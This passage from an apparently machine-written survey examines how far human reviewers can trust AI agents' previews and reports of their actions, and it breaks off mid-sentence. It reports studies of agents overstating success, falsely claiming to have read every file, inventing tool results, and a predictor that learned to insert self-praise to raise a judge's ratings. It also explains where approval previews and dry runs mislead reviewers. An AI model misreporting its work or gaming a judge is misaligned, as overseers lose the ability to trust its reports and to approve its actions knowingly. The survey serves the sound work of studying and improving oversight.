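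Long and colleagues point out another limit, which is that an action can change the state without producing informative output. For example, deleting a file named `report.txt` may print nothing, and the change becomes visible only when a later command tries to read the file. A perfect forecast of the output would then be a blank line. In the test accounts example, even a perfect forecast of the output would leave out the orders.

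The Trace2Env system predicts both an action's output and a list of changes to the state. It uses recordings of past interactions with the environment to build a reference work containing rules, examples and the kinds of state that matter. For each new action, a model looks up relevant entries and proposes an output and state changes. A program then checks the changes against the rules before accepting them. The system also marks whether an old recording can support a fact about the present case or only shows what the output should look like. Without that distinction, a model could copy the `312` from last month's deletion into this month's forecast.

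Models can predict both screens and lines of text. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes two models from Alibaba trained on more than 10 million recorded interactions with terminals, websites, phones and other environments. In one example, an agent taps "Buy Now" on a phone, and the model writes the code for the checkout screen it predicts. In another, an agent runs a Python script, and the model predicts that the script will run out of memory and writes the error report.

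Some systems have the model fill in structured fields as well as write free text. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a model that forecasts the terminal output of a machine-learning experiment before it runs. The model also fills in separate fields for the type of error, if the program would crash, and for the score the experiment would reach. Another program can use these fields to check whether the run is predicted to fail, without parsing the predicted output.

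### Why anyone uses predictions

If a tool offers a dry run, or a harness can run the action on a copy, a prediction adds little. The Qwen Team lists situations in which real execution is infeasible, including irreversible operations, private systems and systems with no public version to copy. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), a survey, adds that agents on the web may wrongly submit, delete or send something, and often have to act before they can know the result. A form on another company's website is a typical case, because the user's harness can't copy the company's servers and the site may offer no test mode.

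So far, developers mostly use these predictions to train agents or to help them choose an action. *From Control to Foresight* (He and Lim, 2026) proposes showing them to users before they approve an action. In its example, an agent is about to book a flight with a one-hour layover. The user would see that the short connection carries a 30 percent risk of delay, and that a later flight avoids that risk for $50 more. Someone who saw only the cheaper flight might approve it without thinking about the connection.

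This would be useful if the 30 percent figure were right, but He and Lim caution that a model's simulations may contain invented details, omit important dependencies or be too optimistic. Their paper is a proposal and does not test whether users make better decisions. The survey also cautions that a predictor that gives wrong answers with high confidence can be worse than no predictor.

### How accurate the predictions are

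The Qwen Team measured accuracy on 2,170 predictions, using a test it built from agents' real interactions. A judge model, GPT-5.2, compared each predicted output with the real environment's output and rated the prediction on format, factual correctness, consistency, realism and completeness. The team converted the average of these ratings to a scale from 0 to 100.

The larger Qwen-AgentWorld model had the highest overall score, 58.71, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 58.25. Before its special training, the same model scored 54.74. The results varied considerably with the type of environment:

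| What the model predicts | Best score | Model with the best score |
|---|---|---|
| Results of web searches | 37.82 | Qwen-AgentWorld (larger model) |
| Web pages after a click or typed text | 54.66 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Terminal output | 59.18 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Phone screens | 61.74 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Results of reading, editing and running code | 68.49 | Qwen-AgentWorld (larger model) |
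| Responses from external tools and databases | 70.10 | GPT-5.4 |
| Desktop screens | 70.20 | Claude Opus 4.6 |

The scores are average ratings, so a score of 59 doesn't mean that 59 percent of the predictions were right. They also depend on which model is the judge. The three judge models tested ranked the predictors in nearly the same order but differed in strictness, and GPT-5.2 was the strictest. The results are from June 2026, and newer models may do better.

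Factual correctness matters most for approval, and all three judges rated it lowest of the five. A model can easily learn what a terminal's output looks like, but it can't know the contents of a particular file it hasn't read. In the team's own use of the simulator, the simulations also became less faithful when the description of the starting state wasn't sufficiently detailed.

The scoring rules were also lenient about the facts that an approval often depends on. The judge required an exact match for results that follow from the interaction, such as the output of a calculation. It accepted a plausible version in the right format for content that was already in the environment, such as an old file. This is fair, since no model could guess the exact contents of an unseen file. But the number of customers with "test" in their addresses is also a fact about existing data, so a judge might accept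 `DELETE 40` as plausible, and the reviewer would still lose 272 customers.

Recorded evidence helps a model make better predictions. Long and colleagues tested their system on single predictions in seven environments, four of them from the Qwen Team's test, and it scored better than ordinary prompting on all five ratings. In two further environments, both text games, they let an agent act inside the simulation and then replayed its actions in the real game, where more of them remained valid than with ordinary prompting.

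*WebATLAS* (Cheng, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) relies even more heavily on recordings, on the grounds that language models are prone to hallucination when they imagine the outcomes of actions. Its agents explore a website in advance and record what each action leads to, and the system looks up these results when it later has to choose between actions. It completed 63 percent of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 53.9 percent for the best earlier system. These figures measure completed tasks rather than correct predictions, and the gain comes from the whole system, which also has a planner and a memory for each site's rules. If no recording of an action exists, the lookup returns only a generic placeholder. This is likely to happen with the most dangerous actions, such as deleting an account, because the exploring agents have good reason not to try them.

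### Learned assurances of success

Training can also make predictions more reassuring without making them more accurate. In the last stage of its training, Qwen-AgentWorld wrote predictions, a judge model rated them, and training made highly rated kinds of text more likely. The judge gave up to five points for each of the five qualities.

The Qwen Team found that the model learned to insert praise for its own output into the predicted results, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. Both raised the ratings without making the predictions closer to what the real environment would return.

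Such a phrase can also easily mislead a reviewer. Real programs often print something similar when they finish, so it doesn't look out of place in a forecast, and a reviewer deciding whether an action is safe will be looking for this kind of confirmation.

The team took three measures against the habit. First, it added a program that marked some predictions right or wrong, and gave the program's result a weight of 10%. The program could do this because the team had the real outputs or could test the answers in some other way. Second, the team told the judge to require an exact match wherever the correct output was fixed, so that praise earned no reward there. Third, it separated the prediction from the model's reasoning and passed only the prediction to the judge.

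The Qwen Team also trained the model to follow instructions about what should happen in a simulation. One example instruction is to simulate a software installation that downloads normally and then fails because the disk is full. This is useful for exposing agents to rare problems, but it would be a weakness in an approval screen, because a sentence in the model's context could determine the forecast regardless of the state of the real disk.

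Developers could easily recreate the incentive that produced the self-praise if they trained a model to predict previews based on whether reviewers clicked "approve". This training would reward any wording that made approval more likely, whether or not the preview turned out to be accurate.

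## How often do model-written accounts disagree with the record?

The Cursor accidents show that a description can match an agent's intentions and still be badly wrong about the effects, but they don't show how often this happens. Measuring this requires agents' descriptions of their actions and a separate record of those actions, such as a diff or a log of tool calls. Descriptions written after the action are the easiest to collect, so most of the figures below concern pull request descriptions and final reports, which agents usually wrote after seeing the results of their commands. Plans and stated intentions are closer to what a reviewer reads before approving an action, and a smaller group of studies compares them with what the agent did next.

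### Pull request texts and their diffs

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared the text of 23,247 pull requests with the code changes in them. Five coding agents wrote the requests, for public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. The researchers used a program that gives each request a score between 0 and 1:

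`score = 0.3 × length + 0.4 × files + 0.3 × task`

The length signal measures whether the amount of text suits the amount of changed code. The files signal measures whether the kinds of file the text mentions, such as tests or documentation, are among the changed files. The task signal measures whether the wording suits the type of work, such as a bug fix. Gong and colleagues counted any score below 0.61 as a strong mismatch. If the files signal drops to 0, for example because the text mentions new tests and the diff contains none, the score is at most 0.60 and the request counts as a strong mismatch. A text that fails only on length can still score 0.70 and pass.

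By this measure, 406 requests, or 1.7 percent, had a strong mismatch. The rate varied by agent, from 0.4 percent for Devin to 8.7 percent for GitHub Copilot. Claude Code's rate of 0.9 percent is based on only two mismatches in 220 requests, so its place in the ranking means little.

The program makes many mistakes, judging by 600 requests that two of the researchers labeled by hand. In this sample, about three quarters of the requests it flagged were real mismatches (a precision of 0.742), and it found only a little over half of the real mismatches (a recall of 0.548). If both figures held for the whole collection, about 300 of the 406 flags would be correct and about 550 requests, or 2.4 percent, would have a strong mismatch. This correction is rough because the researchers chose the 600 requests partly by score, so the sample doesn't mirror the collection.

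The score also can't detect an error in what the code does. If a text describes a planned fix for a login problem and the agent edits the right kind of file in the wrong way, all three signals can be perfect.

Gong and colleagues also classified 432 requests by hand, this time including partial mismatches. In 45.4 percent of them, the text claimed changes that the agent had not made. In 22.0 percent, it understated the scope of the change, as "Removes the 40 test accounts" does. Another 18.8 percent had placeholder or incomplete text. The researchers advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to watch for phrases like "I'm starting to work on it". This suggests that some of the false claims began as announcements of planned work that the agent never delivered, and that nobody corrected them.

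A larger study had more favorable results. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared 24,014 merged agent requests from the same public dataset, AIDev, with 5,081 merged requests by people. It measured how similar descriptions were to their diffs using embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The average similarity was 0.94 for agents and 0.93 for people with one model, and 0.83 and 0.78 with another. By this measure, agents' descriptions were at least as close to their diffs as people's were. None of the other studies in this section includes a human comparison.

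Similarity of meaning is a weak test of whether a description is accurate. "Fixes the login page and adds tests" is close in meaning to a diff that only fixes the login page. Gong and colleagues tried a different embedding model as a detector. It flagged 60 percent of all requests, and only 8.3 percent of its flags in the hand-labeled sample were correct.

Restricting the study to merged requests also removes many of the worst cases. In Gong and colleagues' data, maintainers merged 28.3 percent of the requests with a strong mismatch and 80.0 percent of the others. Among merged requests alone, the mismatch rate works out to 115 in 18,397, or 0.6 percent. The two studies are therefore compatible. Most pull request texts written by agents are about the right change, and a small share claim something the change doesn't contain.

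### Final reports and session logs

A final report usually contains more kinds of claim than a pull request text. The agent may write that the tests pass, that the server is running or that it has found the cause of an error, and a diff can't confirm any of these. Yang and colleagues checked such reports against the session logs. They drew 500 sessions at random from SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions that developers agreed to share, and took at most one report from each, which left 435 reports of work. One researcher checked each report's claims and another verified the judgments. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the log contradicted it or if it went identifiably beyond what the log established, but not merely because the agent hadn't run a test.

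Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24 percent) contained at least one unfaithful claim. Sixty-two contained exactly one, and 57 contained three or more. Yang and colleagues caution that these figures describe their sample and aren't estimates for all of SWE-chat.

To find out which kinds of claim go wrong, the researchers used a separate set of 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. A claim can belong to more than one category, so the shares add up to slightly more than 100 percent.

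| Category | Share of claims | Example from the sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | "Done", after the agent pushed its changes to a branch that the pull request didn't use |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | A count of 14 pending to-do items when there were ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | A firm statement that one audio component caused the silence, when no test had singled it out |
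| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | A claim that a fix was already in a pull request that had merged an hour before the fix existed |

Users can challenge only the errors they notice, so the true mix may be different. Someone who tries the program will soon notice a failed fix, but might never notice a wrong explanation of why a fix worked. Still, in most of the examples the agent did real work. The agent that wrote "Done" had merged the changes and passed 225 tests before it pushed the changes to the wrong place.

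Yang and colleagues also built a detector, FaithDetector, from OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra and their list of error types. It receives a report and the log up to that point, picks out the claims that the log can confirm or refute, and gives a verdict and the evidence for each. They tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 of the reports. Its precision on unfaithful claims was 90.93 percent and its recall was 86.98 percent. F1 combines precision and recall. FaithDetector's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for unfaithful and faithful claims, was 93.06 percent, compared with 80.42 percent when the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra the log and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

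These rates imply that about 480 of the 2,356 claims were unfaithful, that FaithDetector missed roughly 60 of them, and that it wrongly flagged about 40 others. This is a strong result for an automated check, but the researchers scored it against their own annotations, which they acknowledge may share errors with the detector. They also haven't tested it on sessions from private companies.

Other models have done much worse at a similar job. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judge claims from SWE-chat reports against logged actions. Of 99 claims checked, the model judged 67 percent supported, while a person reading the same logs judged only 36 percent supported. In one report, the agent claimed that all tests passed, although it had searched the test files and never run a test. The researchers therefore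 drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts and relied on simpler measures.

One of these measures is omission. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report contained four claims. On average, a report mentioned 9.4 percent of the session's actions. Most omissions are unavoidable, since a report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log. But a report with no false claims can still leave the reader unaware of a consequential command.

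Developers' complaints are another source of evidence. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) searched 20,574 sessions for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. GPT-5.4 was used to find and label the episodes, and human reviewers judged 93 percent of a sample genuine. Of the 16,118 episodes found, 22.58 percent involved an agent misreporting its own work, typically by claiming success too early.

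That figure is a share of complaints, so it doesn't measure how many reports are false. False reports that developers believed aren't in the data. Tang and colleagues found that misreporting grew as a share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, while the overall rate of episodes fell. Its share can grow even if misreporting becomes less common. For example, if episodes fell from 100 to 60 and misreporting fell from 20 to 15, its share would rise from 20 to 25 percent. The increase wasn't statistically significant within either code editors or command-line tools alone.

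### Claims to have read everything

Coding sessions vary too much to compare models cleanly. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) describes OverclaimBench, a test that gave twelve models the same five review tasks, such as checking a payments service before release. In each task, the agent had to review a collection of files small enough to fit in the model's context and report how it had scoped the review.

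They used the logs to determine which files each agent had read, counting a file as read if even one line unique to it had appeared in the agent's context. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9 percent of the 1,140 runs. A judge model then compared each agent's report with the list of unread files. Among the incomplete runs, 52.8 percent of the reports falsely claimed a complete review, and another 27.5 percent didn't disclose the gap. In total, reports were misleading in 80.4 percent of the incomplete runs, or about 55 percent of all runs.

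The share of misleading reports among incomplete runs ranged from 59 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6-luna. Grok-4.6 seldom made an explicit false claim but usually didn't mention that it had left material unread, while Claude Opus 5 either admitted this or falsely claimed to have read everything. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files to test whether the false claims mattered. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 percent of the defects, compared with 32.4 percent for agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed even more, 76.8 percent, but their readers at least knew the rest needed checking.

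The researchers measured these rates on deliberately demanding tasks, using large collections with evidence spread across many files, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behavior. They also developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model. A rate of 80 percent is therefore plausible for long, tedious reviews but would be a poor guess for a short edit.

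Agents sometimes report a tool's result when no tool has run. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) tested 13 agents on simulated calendars, weather services, shops and medical records. Depending on the model, between 0 and 42.5 percent of runs contained such made-up results. This was largely because a model could write a tool call and a final answer in one response, and the harness would accept the answer without running the call. The answer was in effect a prediction of the tool's output, which the harness passed on as a report. A harness that stops the model after each call would prevent this particular error. Gurram used older models, such as GPT-4o.

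### Why 1.7 percent and 37 percent can both be right

The figures from Gong and colleagues and from Yang and colleagues differ by a factor of about 20, but they don't measure the same thing.

| Study | Text | Record | What counts as a mismatch | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | Pull request description | Diff | A low score for the text as a whole | 1.7% of requests |
| Yang and colleagues | Final report | Session log | At least one unfaithful claim | 37.24% of reports |
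| Smyth and colleagues | Report on a file review | Log of what the agent read | A false claim of full coverage, or an undisclosed gap | 80.4% of incomplete runs |
| Tang and colleagues | Anything the agent wrote about its work | The developer's objection | A misreport that the developer objected to | 22.58% of episodes |

The rate depends heavily on whether a study counts reports or individual claims. Yang and colleagues counted a report as unfaithful if any claim in it was, so a longer report has more chances to be counted. If a report makes six claims and each has an independent 5 percent chance of being unfaithful, the chance of at least one is 26 percent. In their data, about one claim in five was unfaithful, and these tended to cluster in the same reports.

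The two studies also use different thresholds for inaccuracy. In calculating the 1.7 percent figure, Gong and colleagues treated a partly accurate description as accurate, whereas Yang and colleagues would count a report with five correct claims and one exaggeration as inaccurate.

The tasks and records also affect the rates. A pull request with the failed fix for the missing database tables could easily pass Gong and colleagues' test, because its text and diff would both be about creating tables. Under Yang and colleagues' standard, the claim that the tables would now exist is unfaithful. The 1.7 percent figure is relevant to whether a description is about the right change, and the 37 percent figure to whether every claim in a report is reliable.

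The evidence is also narrower than the number of studies makes it look, because several of them share data. Both pull request studies use AIDev. Yang and colleagues, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, and Tang and colleagues all use SWE-chat, though Tang and colleagues add a larger collection of sessions. Yang and colleagues also built their initial list of error types from episodes that Tang and colleagues had labeled. Any peculiarity of SWE-chat, such as the heavy use of Claude Code in its sessions, could affect several of these results.

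### Plans and intentions stated in advance

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also compared agents' plans with their later actions. They sorted planned steps and tool calls into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands. Then they looked for the longest sequence of planned steps that also appeared in the log in the same order, allowing other actions in between. With *P* for the plan and *L* for the log, their measure of divergence is:

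`divergence = 1 − (length of the longest shared sequence) / (number of steps in P)`

For example, if an agent plans to read, write and run, but reads, runs and then writes, the longest shared sequence has two steps and the divergence is one third. Across 2,646 sessions with a stated plan, the average divergence was 0.357. On average, agents did not carry out 27.7 percent of the planned steps.

This measure overstates the accuracy of plans because it treats any two shell commands of the same type as equal, even if one deletes 40 accounts and the other deletes 312. It may also understate accuracy. A model extracted the steps from the agents' prose, and about 19 percent of the steps in a hand-checked sample weren't in the text, so some of the "abandoned" steps may never have been part of a plan.

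An agent may have good reason to depart from its plan, since it learns about the project as it works. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found no link between divergence from the plan and whether the developer later changed the agent's code. But even a sensible departure is a problem for approval, because the user agreed to something else.

An agent's final report may not show that the agent departed from its plan. When agents followed their plans, their reports tended to resemble what they did. The further they strayed, the more their reports resembled the original plan. A user who approves a plan and later compares it with the final report could therefore find that the two match, even though the agent did something different.

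Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, applied a stricter test to three smaller models. Each model wrote a plan and then worked through the task one action at a time. The plan stayed in its context, but nothing forced it to follow the plan. A program counted a run as faithful only if every step it could check occurred in the declared order. Extra actions did not disqualify a run. The share of faithful runs ranged from 12 percent, for one model on software repairs, to 68 percent, for another on website tasks.

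Long plans did much worse. For the model Qwen3.6 on one set of website tasks, the share fell from 62 percent for the shortest plans to 4 percent for plans of more than ten steps. Some decline is inevitable under a strict test. If an agent has an 80 percent chance of carrying out each step as declared, independently of the others, it will complete 51 percent of three-step plans but only 11 percent of ten-step plans. A user who approves a long plan is likely to see at least one departure, even from an agent that follows most steps.

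SPADE-Bench (Bu and colleagues, 2026) also compares a declared plan with the tool calls that follow. According to Smyth and colleagues, it puts agents under deliberate pressure and uses simulated tools. It therefore tests whether agents will depart from a plan when they have a reason to, and its rates wouldn't carry over directly to ordinary work.

Agents are much more consistent over a single step. Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, examined 120 runs of three older bug-fixing agents. Before each action, the agent writes a "thought", such as a wish to find where the program uses a certain function. The researchers labeled by hand whether the next action followed from the thought. It did not in 1.4 to 3.7 percent of steps, depending on the agent.

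Those rare mismatches can waste many steps. In one run, an agent meant to refine a promising fix but submitted an empty one. It had the correct fix at step 6, but the confusion kept it working until step 38. Mismatches were also more common in failed runs. For the agent OpenHands, the rate was 3.5 percent in failed runs and 1.0 percent in successful ones, though this doesn't establish that the mismatches caused the failures.

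### From reports to approval prompts

None of these percentages measures errors in the sentence in an approval prompt. A final report condenses dozens of actions, while that sentence usually covers one tool call. Many errors in reports are also false claims about past results, such as those of a test that never ran, and a description of a future action doesn't normally make such claims. Both differences suggest that short descriptions written before an action should contain fewer false statements than final reports.

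If agents misstate the effects of their commands in final reports, however, when the results are already in their context, they are unlikely to describe those effects more accurately in previews, before the results exist.

Agents also don't always act on earlier evidence of an error. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72 percent of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on it. A Claude model made these judgments, so the figures are less certain than careful human labels would be. The same failure could occur in the test-accounts case, where the agent might see a customer's address containing "contest" in a sample of rows and still describe the command as removing only test accounts.

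Of the errors found in reports, overstated success is probably the most likely to appear in descriptions too. In many of Yang and colleagues' cases, the agent took a real step but claimed a wider effect than the step had. An agent can make the same mistake before acting. "Restores the missing tables" goes beyond the text of the command, just as "Restored the missing tables" does, and the agent has even less evidence for it. Omissions should also occur in descriptions, especially short ones, although the figure of one action in eleven applies only to reports on whole sessions.

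Bouzenia and Pradel's low rates measure something different, whether the action fits the agent's words. Under their definition, "Removes the 40 test accounts" and the DELETE command would count as aligned, because the command is a reasonable way to act on that intention. The low rates are therefore good evidence that an agent's description of a single step usually matches the call it writes. They don't measure the call's effects or whether it reaches the system intact. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) found that harnesses sometimes alter calls before execution.

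FaithDetector's accuracy doesn't transfer to approval prompts either, because it depends on a log of what happened, and the action isn't in the log yet when the user is asked to approve it. In the test-accounts case, such a detector could flag that the number 40 came from the project's notes and that the agent never ran a query to confirm it, but it couldn't detect that the command matches 312 accounts.

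## When does a computed preview mislead?

A program can count the matching accounts without relying on the agent's belief that only test accounts have "test" in their addresses, but its preview can still mislead. The preview may leave out part of the action or show an estimate that looks like a measurement. The system may also change before the action runs, or the command that runs may differ from the one the program examined.

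### Effects outside the tool's model

A preview can show only what its program tracks. For example, EXPLAIN omits the deleted orders because PostgreSQL's planner ignores triggers. *Incomplete Explain for delete* (Rouvignac, 2015) describes a deletion that ran for more than 12 hours before somebody cancelled it. For each deleted row, PostgreSQL had to search an entire second table for rows that referred to it. With an index on that second table, the same deletion took 6 seconds. EXPLAIN showed the same plan and estimated cost in both cases.

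PostgreSQL users and developers who replied disagreed about how much EXPLAIN could be improved. Johnston argued that PostgreSQL's built-in foreign key code seldom changes, so EXPLAIN could in theory name the tables involved. Gould objected that a trigger can build its commands while it runs, so nobody can know them beforehand. Both can be right, because Johnston was talking only about foreign keys and Gould's point applies to triggers that users write.

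A trial run inside a transaction executes the triggers, but it can still miss effects outside the database. Suppose the company in the invented example emails everyone whose account it closes. A trigger adds a row to a table called `outgoing_mail`, and a separate program checks that table every minute and sends the messages. During the trial, the mail program can't read the new rows because PostgreSQL hides unfinished changes from other connections, and the rollback then removes them. If the harness counts changes in every table, the preview will show 312 new rows in `outgoing_mail`. It won't show that 272 customers are about to receive a farewell message, so the reviewer has to know what the table is for.

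Terraform plans have a similar gap. Users can attach provisioners, scripts that run on a new server or on the user's own computer. HashiCorp's *Provisioners* explains that Terraform can't include their actions in a plan, because a script can in principle do anything. The plan for a new server would list one resource to add whether the script installs a web server or deletes a backup. HashiCorp recommends trying every alternative before using a provisioner. A harness could search the configuration for provisioners and warn the reviewer that the plan is incomplete.

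### Estimates read as counts

EXPLAIN prints an estimate such as `rows=500` without marking it as approximate. Large errors often arise when conditions depend on each other. If PostgreSQL has no better statistics, it treats the columns as independent and multiplies their individual estimates. EDB (2026), a company that sells PostgreSQL software, gives the example of a table with 50 states and 5,000 cities. Multiplying gives 250,000 state-city combinations, but only 5,000 exist because each city is in one state.

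For conditions in a WHERE clause, the same assumption can make the estimate far too low. Suppose 2 percent of the 25,000 accounts are in Lyon and 4 percent are in the region around it, including Lyon itself. An agent proposes to delete the accounts whose city is Lyon and whose region is that region. The planner's estimate is:

`25,000 × 0.02 × 0.04 = 20`

The second condition excludes nobody, so the command deletes 500 accounts. A database administrator can have PostgreSQL collect statistics on how the columns of one table are related, but according to EDB, these statistics don't capture relationships between tables.

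Databases often underestimate the size of the result when a query combines several tables. *The Case for Cardinality Lower Bounds* (Stoian, Camacho-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) tested PostgreSQL 18 and two other databases on two standard sets of such queries, and all three overwhelmingly underestimated result sizes. This is weak evidence about estimates for a single condition on a single table, such as the search for "test". But in an approval prompt, an underestimate is more dangerous than an overestimate because a small number reassures the reviewer.

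Stoian and colleagues propose calculating a guaranteed minimum. Suppose three customers appear 1, 1 and 2 times in one table and 1, 2 and 3 times in another, and the database doesn't know which of these counts belong to the same customer. Combining the tables gives one row for each matching pair, so the size of the result is a sum of products. The sum is smallest when the largest counts in one table meet the smallest in the other:

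`1 × 3 + 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 7`

The result therefore has at least 7 rows. The proposed method calculates such minimums from a few stored statistics and raises any estimate below them. It corrected 23.6 percent of the underestimates by Microsoft's data warehouse on one of the two sets. If the preview showed a guaranteed minimum of 300 accounts, a reviewer could safely reject a description that mentions 40. So far the method handles only some kinds of condition, and it can't handle a search for text inside an email address.

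Figures from a real execution can also be wrong. In PostgreSQL, EXPLAIN ANALYZE always prints an "actual" row count of zero for steps that combine the results of several index searches, because of a software limitation. In some joins, it counts the same row more than once.

### Values that don't exist yet

Some actions depend on values that the system generates only during the run. Suppose an agent has to delete 100 randomly chosen accounts from the table of 25,000:

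`DELETE FROM accounts WHERE id IN (SELECT id FROM accounts ORDER BY random() LIMIT 100)`

A trial run would report 100 deletions and could list the addresses. The real run would choose again at random, so the count would still be right, but on average fewer than one of the listed accounts would be deleted. The harness could avoid this by choosing the 100 accounts first and putting their numbers into the command. *Transaction simulation, the good, the bad & the ugly* (Persson, 2024), a talk based on two years of simulating blockchain users' transactions, also lists randomness as a reason a simulated outcome can differ from the real one.

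Terraform marks unknown values, but its summary line counts changes that depend on them the same way as other changes. Spacelift's *terraform plan shows changes that are not applied*, a support page from a company that runs Terraform for its customers, describes a plan with the summary "0 to add, 4 to change, 0 to destroy". After the run, Terraform reports one resource added and none changed. Spacelift says Terraform anticipated possible changes and then found most of them unnecessary. That could explain the missing changes, but not the added resource, which the plan didn't list, so the sample output may contain a mistake. A reviewer can still reasonably read a planned change with unknown values as one that might not happen.

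### Names that don't identify the object

A preview can copy a name from the tool call without checking what the name refers to. "Send to: Alex" is an accurate copy of the call, but it doesn't help a reviewer who knows two people called Alex.

Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, tested how often agents choose the right tool but the wrong object. Their 60 tasks involved easily confused names in emails, calendars, documents, customer records and issue trackers. None of the five models chose the wrong tool. When agents used methods that didn't first settle who or what was meant, they acted on the wrong object in 24.0 to 26.0 percent of runs. Methods that required a single clear match eliminated these errors, but agents using them completed fewer tasks because they stopped to ask. The researchers chose the tasks for their ambiguity, so the error rate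 in ordinary work is probably much lower.

A program can often look up the name and show Alex's full email address and employer, so the reviewer could notice the mistake. An identifier alone, like the volume code in the PocketOS accident, can be as unhelpful as a name. A useful preview there would also have shown that the volume held production data.

File names can mislead in the same way. In July 2026, the security company Wiz reported in *GhostApproval* that approval dialogs in several coding assistants named a different file from the one written, even though the model's reasoning had identified the real target in some cases.

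### Changes between the preview and the action

A preview describes the system as it was when the program examined it. If the harness counts 312 matching accounts in the morning, and three more customers with "contest" in their addresses sign up before the reviewer approves in the afternoon, the command will delete 315 accounts. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *Mind the Gap* (2025) applies the term to agents that read something in one step and act on it in a later step, assuming nothing has changed.

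Even a short gap between preview and signature can be expensive. Scam Sniffer's *Transaction Simulation Spoofing* describes a blockchain user who visited a fraudulent site and was asked to sign what looked like a small claim. The wallet's simulation showed a tiny gain, which was apparently correct at the time. The site's operators then changed the data that the transaction depended on, and the user signed about 30 seconds later. The transaction emptied the wallet of 143.45 ether, or about $460,895.

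Ordinary websites change as well. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, show the homepage of *Forbes* loading an advertisement over the spot where an agent is about to click. They express the general problem with a function, Bind(*a*, *s*), which gives the element or value that action *a* refers to when the page is in state *s*. If *s*₁ is the page that the agent looked at and *s*₂ is the page when it acts, the action goes wrong when:

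`Bind(a, s₁) ≠ Bind(a, s₂)`

The researchers tested ten open-source browser agents on nine pages they had built and five real websites. All ten failed on at least one kind of change. Agents that clicked at screen coordinates failed when the layout moved. Agents that selected a button through the page's code often still worked, because the code still pointed to the same button. But finding the same button doesn't help if the price beside it rises from $500 to $700, above the user's limit of $600. An approval to click "Buy" has the same weakness unless it includes the price. The researchers chose when the built pages changed, so the study shows that the agents are vulnerable but doesn't measure how often this happens in everyday browsing.

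Many changes to a record don't affect whether an action is safe. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent about to release a saved copy of data that has passed validation. The copy's record is at version 17. If someone updates an audit field, the version rises to 18 and the release is still safe. A failed validation check also raises it to 18, but then the agent shouldn't release the data.

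One test covered 16 kinds of operation on a PostgreSQL database under eleven conditions: five with harmful changes, five with harmless changes and one with no change. A second program made each change at the worst moment, after the check and just before the write. Checking first and then writing in a separate step led to unsafe writes in 45.5 percent of trials, the same rate as not checking at all. That is five elevenths, the share of conditions that were harmful, so the check apparently stopped none of the harmful changes. The rate in a real system would depend on how often something changes between the check and the write.

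Rejecting an action whenever its record had a new version number stopped every harmful change, but it also blocked 80 percent of the harmless ones. A harness that discarded previews by this rule would often make reviewers approve the same action again unnecessarily. The most precise method checked the safety conditions themselves as part of the write. It blocked no harmless changes and let through no harmful ones from the main test, but it missed all five additional hazards that its conditions didn't cover.

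### Dry runs that follow a different path

A dry run is reliable only if it examines the same things that the real run will change. Programmers often write the two modes as separate branches, as in this invented script for clearing out old exports:

```
if dry_run:
    print(list_files("exports"))
else:
    delete_tree("exports")
```

Here `list_files` returns the files directly inside the folder, while `delete_tree` removes the folder and everything below it. If the folder contains twelve old exports and a subfolder of invoices, the dry run lists only the exports, but the real run also deletes the invoices. Both functions work as their programmer intended. Persson warns of a similar problem on blockchains, where a stored program can behave differently in a simulation than in a real transaction.

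The two runs can also diverge before they reach the tool. For the preview, a harness might send the agent's SQL straight to the database, while the real command goes through a Windows batch file. Windows treats text between two percent signs in a batch file as a variable name and replaces it with the variable's value. If no variable called `test` exists, `LIKE '%test%'` becomes `LIKE ''`. The preview shows 312 accounts, but the real command deletes only accounts with an empty address.

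That mistake happens to be harmless. But suppose the task were to keep the matching accounts and delete the rest, so the agent wrote `NOT LIKE '%test%'`. The preview would correctly show 24,688 accounts. The altered condition, `NOT LIKE ''`, would delete all 25,000, assuming they all have an address.

### When the program receives a different command

A reviewer who ignores every preview and reads only the exact command still assumes that the program will receive the command shown on the screen. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (October 2026) examines this assumption. It defines intent-execution correspondence as the property that the executed action matches the action the model's tool call denotes, given the tool's description. "Intent" here means the call as written, regardless of what the user wanted, so the command that deletes 272 customers along with the test accounts would have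 this property if it reached the database unchanged.

A command passes through five hops between the model and the program:

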